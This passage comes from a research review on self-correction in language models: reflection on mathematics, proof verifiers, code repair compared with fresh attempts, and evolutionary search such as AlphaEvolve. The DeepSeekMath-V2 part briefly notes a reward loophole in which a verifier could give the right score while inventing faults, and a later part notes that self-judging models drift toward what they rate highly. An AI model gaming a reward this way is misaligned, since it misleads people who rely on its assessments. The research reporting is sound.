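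Over 90% of the reflections left the answer as it was, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times on MATH-500 but 4.3 times on the much harder AIME 2024 problems. (Two of the eight models went the other way.)

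The training results support the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on sets of transcripts cut off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth stated answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest transcripts scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and 0.3 from better reflection. Training on transcripts filled with successful corrections worked no better than training on ones filled with confirmations. They also found that reinforcement learning had improved two open models' first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and their gain from reflection by 0.3 and 0.1.

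### What the first-answer measure leaves out

The gains were small partly because there were few errors to fix. On MATH-500, 92.2% of Qwen3-8B's first answers and 97.4% of its final answers were right, a gain of about 5 points that removed two thirds of the errors. Across the eight models, reflection removed between 29% and 67% of the errors on that set, and almost none on AIME 2024. The models were therefore reflecting most where reflection helped, which makes the pattern look less wasteful than Kang and colleagues suggest. However, the marking model sometimes mistakes an intermediate value for an answer. Since so few first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, even a modest number of these mistakes would exaggerate the corrections.

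Cutting off the reflection is a more direct test. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. That may still be a good trade for a company paying for the tokens.

The larger gap is that the measure leaves out every correction made before the first answer. One problem that Kumar and colleagues use as an example asks for the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, if *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. The product has the same remainder as 4 × 6 × 8. A model that writes 182, rechecks the multiplication, changes it to 192 and then answers 3 has corrected itself, but the measure records a correct first try. On AIME 2024, about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's tokens come before the first answer, and that is where it would abandon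 a bad approach. The finding that reinforcement learning mostly improves first answers could therefore mean that it teaches models to correct themselves earlier.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at the whole transcript. They had GPT-4o search more than a million transcripts, mostly from small models that they had trained by reinforcement learning, for points where the model drops one strategy for another. It found such shifts in only 6.3% of them. On mathematics, their smallest model was right in 14% of the transcripts with a shift and 33% of those without.

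This does not show that changing course does harm, because a model is more likely to change course when a problem is going badly. Comparing transcripts of the same problem reduces the difference from 18 points to about 8, and even then the runs with a shift may be the ones that had already gone wrong. The search also relied on explicit cues such as "wait", so it would miss changes of plan that the model didn't state. DeepSeek-R1 got only about half of the MATH-500 problems right in this experiment, while a later version got 98% in Kang's, so the set-up probably kept it from reasoning as it normally does.

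When and how often a model backtracks seems to matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 Qwen3-8B transcripts on AIME problems and found that early, isolated backtracking was often compatible with a right answer. Wrong answers more often came with repeated backtracking late in the transcript, which looks less like repairing a step than like floundering.

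d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced the issue by asking for a second attempt with a cue to reconsider. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers fixed and 23,500 broken. They take this as evidence that the effect is more than random flipping. But the fix rate and the break rate both come to about 23%, so the score rose because most answers were wrong to begin with.

### Training a model to check proofs

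The best evidence for trained self-checking comes from mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final answer to check against an answer key, and even when it has one, a model can reach it through a faulty argument. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, but the systems described here write theirs in ordinary prose.

Learning to solve problems does not seem to teach a model to check proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to solve mathematics problems. The share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly stayed at 48%. Training the same model to check proofs raised this share to 75%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% and 75% with no special training.

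Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a model around this skill. Before the training, their proof writer tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The training had three parts:

- **A verifier.** Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. This left a loophole, since it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults.
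- **A check on the verifier.** A *meta-verifier* judged whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With this in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as the meta-verifier itself rated them.
- **A proof writer that grades itself.** It writes a proof and then an assessment of it. The proof's score counts for 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment for 24%.

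This scheme rewards a model for admitting faults in its proof, but rewards it more for finding and fixing them. A worthless proof presented as perfect scores 0, the same proof with its faults admitted scores 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

Shao and colleagues then let the model revise its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. Average scores rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight, but the verifier that graded these proofs had also supplied the training reward. Human experts graded the larger runs, which started with 64 proofs per problem and revised them for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which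 the best human score was 90.

Strong models can solve hard problems by checking and revising their work, even without this training. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used only prompts. The model writes a proof, improves it, lists its faults in the role of a strict grader, and revises it. The software accepts a proof once it passes five checks in a row. The method solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 21% to 38% when they each wrote 32 solutions and picked the best.

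That comparison does not hold compute equal, because Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure as many times as they needed. They also note that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft, so some of the gain came from having more tokens to finish its reasoning. But an outside group, MathArena, ran the Gemini version of the procedure on a university competition and got 94.5%, against 57.7% for the model alone.

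The untrained loop stalls with a weaker model. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) ran Qwen3-8B for up to 20 rounds on problems it rarely or never solved. The verifier's scores kept rising while accuracy stayed flat. To train a better verifier, they showed one copy of the model the reference solution, which makes a flaw much easier to find, and taught another copy to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. This training raised accuracy after the last round from 20.6% to 27.4% on the hard mathematics problems. On the hardest science questions, accuracy was 21.0%, compared with 2.1% for the untrained loop and 1.5% for a single answer.

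They then trained the problem solver inside the loop. Its accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% before any feedback, and from 30.4% to 43.3% after 20 rounds. Further ordinary reinforcement learning had produced no improvement. Like Kang and colleagues, they found that training on corrections improves the first try, but here the gain from revising also grew, from about 7 points to 12.

### The gain from each round

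*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of what each round adds. The Nvidia researchers built a successor to the DeepSeekMath-V2 loop on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model, and tested it on 30 olympiad problems worth 7 points each. Each model wrote 128 proofs, checked them, and revised the best ones in later rounds. The table gives the total score, out of 210, for the proofs the loop had accepted so far. Three models from other companies graded the proofs. The last column shows a larger run that combined all three versions.

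| Round | General model | Version trained on example proofs | Version trained by reinforcement learning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 70 | 47 | 91 |
| 2 | 72 | 98 | 82 | 160 |
| 3 | 93 | 112 | 109 | 167 |
| 4 | 114 | 126 | 137 | 167 |
| 6 | 142 | 147 | 151 | 167 |
| 8 | 145 | 147 | 152 | 167 |

Gains continue for several rounds and then nearly stop. The curves are probably steeper than they would be on a typical set of problems, because Moshkov and colleagues chose these 30 problems after a trial run with the general model, and for a third of them the loop had first accepted a proof between rounds 3 and 8.

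Revision also seems to have worked better than fresh attempts. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, a round of 128 revisions raised the number of accepted problems from 7 to 12. In a separate test, another 128 fresh attempts raised the number only from 13 to 14. The two tests used different acceptance rules, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large.

The loop depends on an extremely strict verifier. In the combined system, two versions of the model each judged a proof eight times, and the system rejected the proof if any of the 16 judgments was unfavourable. On a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and rejected 81% of the right ones. Requiring only 14 favourable judgments would have let through 17% of the wrong proofs. Rejecting a right proof does little harm here, because the proof stays in the pool for revision and the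 system can still submit it at the end, but accepting a wrong one ends the search.

The system entered IMO 2026 and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. It solved four problems, three in the first round and one after revision. The official graders gave it one point for each of the other two problems, less than the model graders had given. The independent jury of models made the same mistake as the system's own verifier, so more model judges would probably not have caught it.

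### Tasks without checkable answers

Proofs have no answer key, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. There is no similar agreement on what makes advice, essays or plans good, and there is little evidence that self-checking learned on mathematics carries over to them.

The most direct test is *RefineBench* (2025), which has 1,000 problems in 11 fields and grades each response against a checklist. Most models gained little from revising their own work over five turns, and reasoning models also struggled. They kept revising the points they had already covered and could not identify the ones they had missed. When given feedback on what was missing, most improved a great deal. These models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

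Training directly on open-ended work is more promising. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes training a model on short fiction and health questions using only data the model generated itself, on the premise that a model can recognise a good story more easily than it can write one. Human judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original's 70.5% of the time. This shows that the model writes better, but doesn't establish that it revises better. A model that judges its own work can also drift towards whatever it happens to rate highly, and the paper warns that high-scoring shortcuts are easy to find in these fields.

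Developers seem to be moving away from unaided self-correction. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), nearly all of this year's new self-refinement systems base their critiques on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or a source they have looked up, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

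## Code repair with test results, compared with starting afresh

In coding, outside feedback usually comes from running the program. After a failed test, the system can use its remaining budget to repair the program or to generate a new one from scratch. Test results should favour repair, because the model doesn't have to detect on its own that the program is wrong. But a model that repairs failed code may also stick too closely to it.

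### The repair tree

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing code with starting afresh, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, an open model from Meta. To build what they call a *repair tree*, the model first writes several programs for a problem, and the software runs them all on the tests. If none passes, the model explains what is wrong with each program and writes one or more repairs. Ten first programs with one repair each make 20 programs, so the researchers compared that tree with 20 fresh programs. They counted an explanation and its repair as one program, but the trends were the same when they counted tokens.

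GPT-4 did better with many first programs and one repair each than with few first programs and many repairs each. On 300 interview and competition problems from a set called APPS, ten first programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two first programs with ten repairs each had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh ones. A larger set of first programs is more likely to include one that is nearly right, and such a program has the best chance of being repaired.

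Even the best of about 20 tree shapes gave modest gains, of up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, and up to 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. Selecting the best results slightly overstates the benefit of repair. Olausson and colleagues also found it hard to predict when repair would do better than starting afresh, because models tend to repair well on the same problems they can solve afresh.

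The researchers traced the weakness to the models' explanations of their bugs. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5's programs, and when either model wrote them for Code Llama's, repair beat fresh attempts at every budget. In a small test with human programmers, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with its own explanations to 52.6% with the programmers' explanations. GPT-4 could evidently write many fixes that it could not work out for itself. The result with a stronger model's explanations is less useful than it looks, because the comparison was with fresh attempts by the weaker model, and anyone who can ask GPT-4 to explain a bug can also ask it to write the program.

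### Larger gains with newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports the most favourable recent results. Arimbur gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four chances to repair their code after a failed first attempt. Pass rates rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, with most of the gain coming from the first two repairs. Even the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 9.8 points on HumanEval.

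A repair loop that stops at the first program to pass the tests cannot lower the score, so a gain for every model is less impressive. Repair can lower the score when the new program automatically replaces the old one and hidden tests determine the result. On *FindStatBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks from combinatorics, one repair attempt per task by a large Qwen model improved its program on 385 tasks, worsened it on 274 and made no difference on 1,670.

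Some of the gains in Arimbur's study also have little to do with debugging. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting the code from its first reply. On 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16%, and Arimbur attributes the initial 0% partly to the required input and output format. An error message that reveals the format is useful, but a clearer first prompt might have helped as much.

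Arimbur then compared repair with five fresh attempts on HumanEval, using four of the models.

| Model | Repair: solved | Fresh attempts: solved | Repair: tokens | Fresh attempts: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

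Repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of the four models, but the two methods differed in temperature as well as feedback. Arimbur ran repair at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, and fresh attempts at 0.8, which makes the output more varied. A low temperature may improve each program but may also make the model more likely to repeat a failed one, so this difference could have favoured either method.

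The margins between repair and fresh attempts are also small. Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% of the problems after two repairs in the main experiment, but 87.8% in a later run with the same repair prompt. This 3.1-point difference is larger than the 2.4 points by which repair beat fresh attempts for this model.

The token counts are more misleading. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, but the count for fresh attempts covers five programs for every problem, including the many problems that the first program solved. If fresh attempts had also stopped at the first success, Llama 3.3 70B would have used roughly 70,000 tokens on them instead of 231,000, well below the 112,000 that repair used.

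### Which errors models can repair

Repairs succeed more often when the error message gives more information about the fault. On HumanEval, the models Arimbur tested repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the program uses a name it never defined, and about 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns a wrong result. The message for a name error identifies the missing name, while an assertion error shows only that the result is wrong, as when the median function in the first section returned 3 instead of 2.5. On MBPP, where problems are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

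Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar ranking on much harder problems. They started with 450 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews, kept the 32 that four models had failed most often, and allowed up to ten rounds in Python and in Java. They counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more test cases, which is a lenient standard.

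| Error | Number seen | Fixed in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile (Java only) | 17 | 88% |
| Crashes while running, Python | 29 | 83% |
| Crashes while running, Java | 17 | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 1,184 | 34% |
| Too slow | 230 | 20% |

Wrong answers and slow programs made up about 95% of the failures on these hard problems, so the errors that models fix easily mattered little. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, improved on 52% to 60% of their wrong answers, about twice the rate of the two non-reasoning models.

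Two cases from the study show why slow programs are so hard to repair. On a problem about making all the numbers in a list equal at the lowest cost, o4-mini's first program tried too few target values. Each failing test exposed a case the program had missed, the model added more values, and its third program passed. On a problem about paths through a tree, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs that passed more than 99.5% of the test cases and ran out of time on the rest. The feedback was to make the algorithm faster, which presumably gave the model no new information, and adjusting details could not replace the slow method the program was built on.

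Neither study measured how often a fresh attempt succeeds after each type of error, so they don't show whether it is better to repair the easy error types and start afresh on the others, as Arimbur suggests for weaker models. A missing name on an easy problem would probably disappear in a fresh program too. Zhang and Kothari also chose problems that the models had just failed, so some of the later successes would have happened with any further attempt.

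### A placebo for test feedback

A retry sometimes succeeds whatever the prompt contains, much as some patients recover whatever pill they take. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, therefore tested repair against a placebo. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small open coding models, and the tasks were 378 problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. After a failed first attempt, each model got up to eight retries in each of four conditions, all at the same temperature:

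- Resampling: the original prompt with nothing added.
- Placebo: the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- Feedback: the failed program, the input on which it failed, and the expected and actual outputs.
- Reflection: the same as feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in writing before changing the code.

The difference between resampling and placebo is the effect of seeing the failed program, and that between placebo and feedback is the effect of the test result.

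| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with feedback gained 12 points over a single attempt, while resampling gained 18 and used half the tokens. At 7 billion parameters, resampling and the best repair condition were statistically tied, but reflection still used two and a half times as many tokens as resampling. The test results added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over the placebo at the three model sizes. None of these differences is statistically significant, though with 378 problems a real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected.

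Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, which he measured by comparing each program with the one before. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% with resampling. Longer prompts alone don't explain the lower scores, because adding solved examples of other problems had no measurable effect. Verma repeated the test with DeepSeek-Coder, another family of open models. The placebo scored 13.8 points lower than resampling at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points lower at 6.7 billion.

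These figures clearly show that small models copy their failed programs, but copying may not account for the whole loss. Reflection made near-copies about a third less common, yet the smallest model solved the same number of problems with reflection as with the placebo.

Verma also reports that the loss shrinks as a model's first attempts get better, with a correlation of 0.96 across six set-ups. Much of that is arithmetic, because a model that fails fewer problems has fewer to retry. As a share of the problems that each model failed at first, the loss is 14% to 18% for the four weakest set-ups, 11% for the next and 7% for the strongest. Stronger models still seem to lose less, but the trend is gentler than the correlation suggests and depends on the top two set-ups.

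In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) ran a similar experiment on even harder cases for small models. It covered 290 problem-model pairings in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each condition allowed four more programs, and a success had to pass hidden tests too. Resampling solved 26 of the 290. Showing only the failed code solved 8, and adding facts from the test run raised this to 26. Generic bullet points of the same shape, used in place of those facts, solved 15 fewer.

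İşcan found that the content of the feedback mattered, but Verma did not. The selection of problems may explain the difference, but İşcan's result reversed in a small separate sample, so it is still unclear whether the content matters for models of this size. In both studies, test feedback at best offset the harm of showing the model its failed program.

### Recovery on problems already within reach

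Much larger models also get stuck on failed programs. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* describes runs of up to ten retries by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of coding problems. Of the runs that never recovered, about 38% produced the same wrong program for all ten retries when the model was given only a critique, and about 49% did when the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts. Including the full history did not raise the overall recovery rate, and it reduced the rate on the competition problems in APPS by 7.5 points.

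The first retry produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. After that retry, the runs that eventually recovered were already 46 points ahead of the others. A program that has made no progress after one or two repairs is therefore a poor candidate for another.

The same study included several first attempts at each problem. A failed attempt was 36 times more likely to be repaired successfully if at least one other first attempt at the same problem had passed. Repair rarely worked on problems that fresh attempts couldn't solve, which is where it would be most valuable. When another first attempt had passed, the software already had a working program and didn't need the repair.

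This means that a high recovery rate is weak evidence about repair unless the study also reports how often fresh attempts solve the same problems. It does not prove that fresh attempts would have done better, because some problems are easier by every method. A handful of first attempts is also too few to distinguish a problem that the model never solves from one that it solves one time in twenty.

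### Success per dollar

Giving each method the same number of attempts matches their budgets only roughly, because one attempt by an agent that edits and runs code can cost many times as much as a single reply. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) derives a rule for comparing methods that differ in both cost and success rate.

Suppose one run of a method costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, and each run is independent of the others. A budget of *C* dollars pays for *C*/*c* runs, and the chance that they all fail is

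(1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*)

Taking the logarithm turns the power into a product:

ln(chance that all fail) = −*C* × [−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*]

Every method has the same budget, so the best one has the largest −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*, where *p* is the chance that a run succeeds and *c* is the cost of a run. A $1 method that succeeds 30% of the time scores 0.357, and a $4 method that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.229. The $1 method is therefore better, even though each run is more likely to fail. A $12 budget buys twelve runs of the $1 method, which all fail 1.4% of the time, or three runs of the $4 method, which all fail 6.4% of the time.

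A simpler measure divides cost by success rate, which gives the average spending per success when runs can continue without limit. It can disagree with the logarithmic rule. A method that costs $2.50 per run and succeeds 70% of the time costs $3.57 per success on average, slightly more than the $3.33 of the $1 method. But with a budget of $5, it has a 91% chance of success, compared with 83% for the $1 method. The logarithmic rule is the right one for a fixed budget that covers many runs.

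The rule also suggests that beyond some length, continuing a run adds too little chance of success to justify the extra cost, and the money is better spent on a new run. An agent resends its growing transcript with every call, and in one case that Dong and Shigida measured, its cost rose roughly with the square of the number of calls.

Dong and Shigida applied this to 216 programming contest problems from Codeforces, all published after the models' release. They compared independent single replies with SWE-agent, a widely used framework that lets a model edit and run code in a terminal. They also tried dividing the agent's budget among three separate runs. The independent single replies solved more problems than either form of agent at every budget up to $2 per problem, and also when the researchers counted calls instead of dollars.

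Another model, GPT-4.1, classified what went wrong in the agents' failed runs. The most common weakness, at 19.3%, was an algorithm that was too slow. Cycling through similar wrong approaches accounted for 7.4%. Running code in a terminal does little to fix a slow algorithm, because a timeout doesn't show the agent a better one.

The set-up favoured independent attempts because the official Codeforces judge checked up to 50 programs per problem and picked out the correct one, while an agent run seems to have ended in one submission. With a weaker check, the false-acceptance ceiling from the second section would limit what the extra attempts could achieve. Dong and Shigida also tested only one agent framework, and note that an agent designed for contests might do better.

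Like the pass@k formula, the rule applies to individual problems, not to a benchmark's average. If the $1 method solves the same 30% of problems on every run and never solves the rest, repeating it solves no additional problems, and the $4 method becomes the better choice.

### Graphics code and whole repositories

The evidence is more mixed on longer debugging tasks. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 213 broken programs for graphics chips. A repair counted only if the program was correct and reached at least 70% of a reference speed. Each model got five calls, either as one continuous debugging session or as five separate tries from the same starting prompt.

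Four of the seven models did better with a continuous session, by up to 9.9 points for Qwen3.6-Plus. Two did better with separate tries, and one was unaffected. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 5.6 points higher with separate tries, which goes against the idea that repair works better than starting afresh as models improve. GPT-5.4 still used the feedback, as its score in continuous sessions rose from 31.0% with no feedback to 43.7% with detailed feedback.

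In both arms of this experiment, every try began with the broken program and its error log. The results therefore show whether a model should see its own failed repairs, but not whether it should repair the program at all. The software ended a continuous session early when the model resubmitted a program or made no progress, so that arm sometimes used fewer than its five calls.

The comparison changes again for bugs in a full software repository, because the model has to find the relevant files and learn how they behave before it can write a sensible fix. Even the first attempt therefore involves exploring and testing. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 83.3% on the self-contained problems in LiveCodeBench but 15.6% on the repository tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In one of the paper's examples, a bug report for the web framework Django did not give the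 name that Python uses for the encoding of ".Z" files, and the model wrongly guessed "Z". Starting afresh from the same report could easily produce the same guess, while running the relevant Python function once would show the correct name.

Longer runs help on such tasks up to a point. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the limit on an agent's steps from 25 to 150, and the share of issues it resolved rose to 61.4%. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), a smaller model gained little beyond about 140 steps, and its longest runs seldom succeeded because the agent was usually stuck retrying approaches that didn't work. *SWE-Lego* then used several parallel runs and a verifier to choose among them.

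For repository tasks, the choice is therefore mostly between continuing from a failed run and starting a new run that can explore just as freely. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real bugs in Python projects. Each retry started from the original files. The model received either no information about the failure, the transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson it had written about the failure, a short digest of the test results, or both the lesson and the digest.

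A plain retry fixed 29.8% of the failures. The four kinds of memory raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised. At the average costs that Ye and colleagues report, Dong and Shigida's rule gives a score of about 17 per dollar for a plain retry, 20 with the transcript and 16 with the lesson. These scores are too close to rank on this sample.

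These results are more encouraging for repair than those from small models, since seeing the failure did no clear harm and may have helped. Part of the possible benefit is that retries with memory less often ended without any change to the code. But retries that had seen earlier test results more often broke other tests in the project, which a check limited to the original bug would miss. Success depended more on the particular failure than on the method. Of the 181 failures, 63 were not fixed by any kind of retry, and 17 were fixed by all five.

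### Mixing repair with fresh attempts

A system can also decide after each failure whether to repair or start again. Arimbur describes one such method, REx, by Tang and colleagues, which treats the decision as a trade-off between exploiting a promising program and exploring new ones. REx uses Thompson sampling, a standard technique for choosing among options whose success rates are unknown. For each option, REx draws a random success rate from the range that is plausible given the option's record, then picks the option with the highest draw.

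Suppose one program passes nine of ten tests and another passes two. The software would usually repair the first. If those repairs kept failing, the first program's plausible range would move down, and the software would more often choose the other program or a fresh one. The random draws keep it from abandoning an option entirely after a few failed repairs. But the method needs a score that reflects real progress. DeepSeek-R1's ten slow programs, for example, passed nearly every test case and would have looked promising throughout.

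Simpler mixtures of repair and fresh starts fix the schedule in advance. The best trees in Olausson and colleagues' study did this, with many first programs and one repair for each. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) describes a model that tries an exercise in its ordinary mode, then switches to a slower reasoning mode. The model solved 222 and 219 exercises in two runs when it started a fresh conversation at the switch, compared with 215 to 217 when it could still see its failed attempts. *Escalate on Failure* calls the benefit likely but modest.

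Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents and found that 11 of them combine several kinds of loop. Aider repairs its edits automatically when tests fail, up to a set number of times. Agentless writes 20 separate patches by default and picks one by majority vote. Moatless Tools can search a tree of partial solutions, returning to an earlier branch when a later one goes badly. Rombaut did not compare the agents' performance, so these findings don't show that combining loops works better.

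Guidance in a retry prompt can also help for reasons that have little to do with the failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) covers agents that act by writing short programs. The agents recovered from 87.8% of failed first attempts within five retries when the retry prompt included a fixed block of advice about the task, about the same as the 87.1% when it included guidance matched to each failure. When the researchers put the fixed advice and the rest of the retry instructions in the first prompt, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. Within six attempts, agents given this prompt succeeded on 92.4% of scenes, compared with 89.6% for agents given matched guidance, and used about a fifth fewer tokens per success.

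## Large searches with an automatic check in mathematics, algorithms and software

Most of the coding experiments in the previous section stopped after a few attempts per problem, but some of the best-known results of trial and error come from searches that make thousands of attempts, with a program scoring each one. Such a search can succeed even if nearly every attempt fails, provided the check almost never passes a wrong answer. Mathematics suits this approach because many mathematical objects, such as dense packings of circles, are very hard to find but easy to measure. The results are real, but it is less clear how much the elaborate search procedures contributed to them, because much simpler ones often do about as well.

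### How evolutionary program search works

In evolutionary program search, a language model keeps rewriting programs and software keeps the ones that score well. A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each attempt is a program that outputs the centres and radii of the circles. The search repeats five steps:

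1. The software stores programs and their scores in an archive. At the start, this may hold a single trivial program.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scores. CodeEvolve, an open-source system that Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe in *CODEEVOLVE*, often picks programs with a probability proportional to 1 divided by their rank. Among three programs, it would pick the best 55% of the time, the second 27% and the third 18%.
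3. A language model receives the parent, along with a few other programs for inspiration, and writes a changed version.
4. The software runs the new program under a time limit and scores the output. For the circles, it checks that none overlap or stick out of the square, then adds up the radii. A program that crashes scores zero.
5. The software decides which programs to keep. If it kept only the top scorers, the archive would soon fill with near-copies of one program. Many systems therefore sort programs by some feature, such as length, and keep the best of each kind. They may also run several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally copy good programs between them.

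This resembles code repair, except that the parent program usually works already and the aim is a higher score. The archive also limits anchoring, because the software can return to a different program when one series of changes stops producing improvements.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, used this loop to find new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. But it evolved only one function of 10 to 20 lines at a time and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

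*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) is the most informative account of AlphaEvolve because it reports the system's failures as well as its successes. The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) has since listed further records, including better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers in combinatorics.

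Matching the best known result is sometimes the best possible outcome. The moving-sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can pass round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A mathematician had recently proved that a known shape is optimal, and AlphaEvolve found a shape with an area within 0.02% of that optimum.

Other failures are harder to interpret. One problem dating from 1935 is to place 65 points so that no eight of them form the corners of a convex octagon. The best arrangement AlphaEvolve found still had one octagon. The search may have been too weak, or no such arrangement may exist, as mathematicians conjecture, and a failed search can't show which explanation is right.

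Ordinary code, rather than the language model, did most of the trial and error. In the team's usual mode, the model writes a search program, which then has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One call to the model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. Broad searches tend to do best early on and fine adjustments later, so several programs may contribute in turn to the final object.

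People also contributed a lot. In one problem, the goal is to place as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Researchers had placed 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but had not managed it in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve placed 112 in a few days, after the team advised it that the best arrangement was probably close to symmetrical, with most points near the edges. In another experiment, on objects called Nikodym sets, the system did not come close to the best known size until the prompt stated that this size was possible. It then reached that size without being told how. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system always did much better when an expert in the problem used it.

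More expensive models were not always better value. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less. The cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions for Nikodym sets. Mixing in some calls to a weaker model sometimes worked better than using strong models alone, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches.

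The loop mainly added speed and breadth. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team took a day or two per problem, often outside its own fields. The team considers AlphaEvolve good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new idea.

### Flaws in the scoring code

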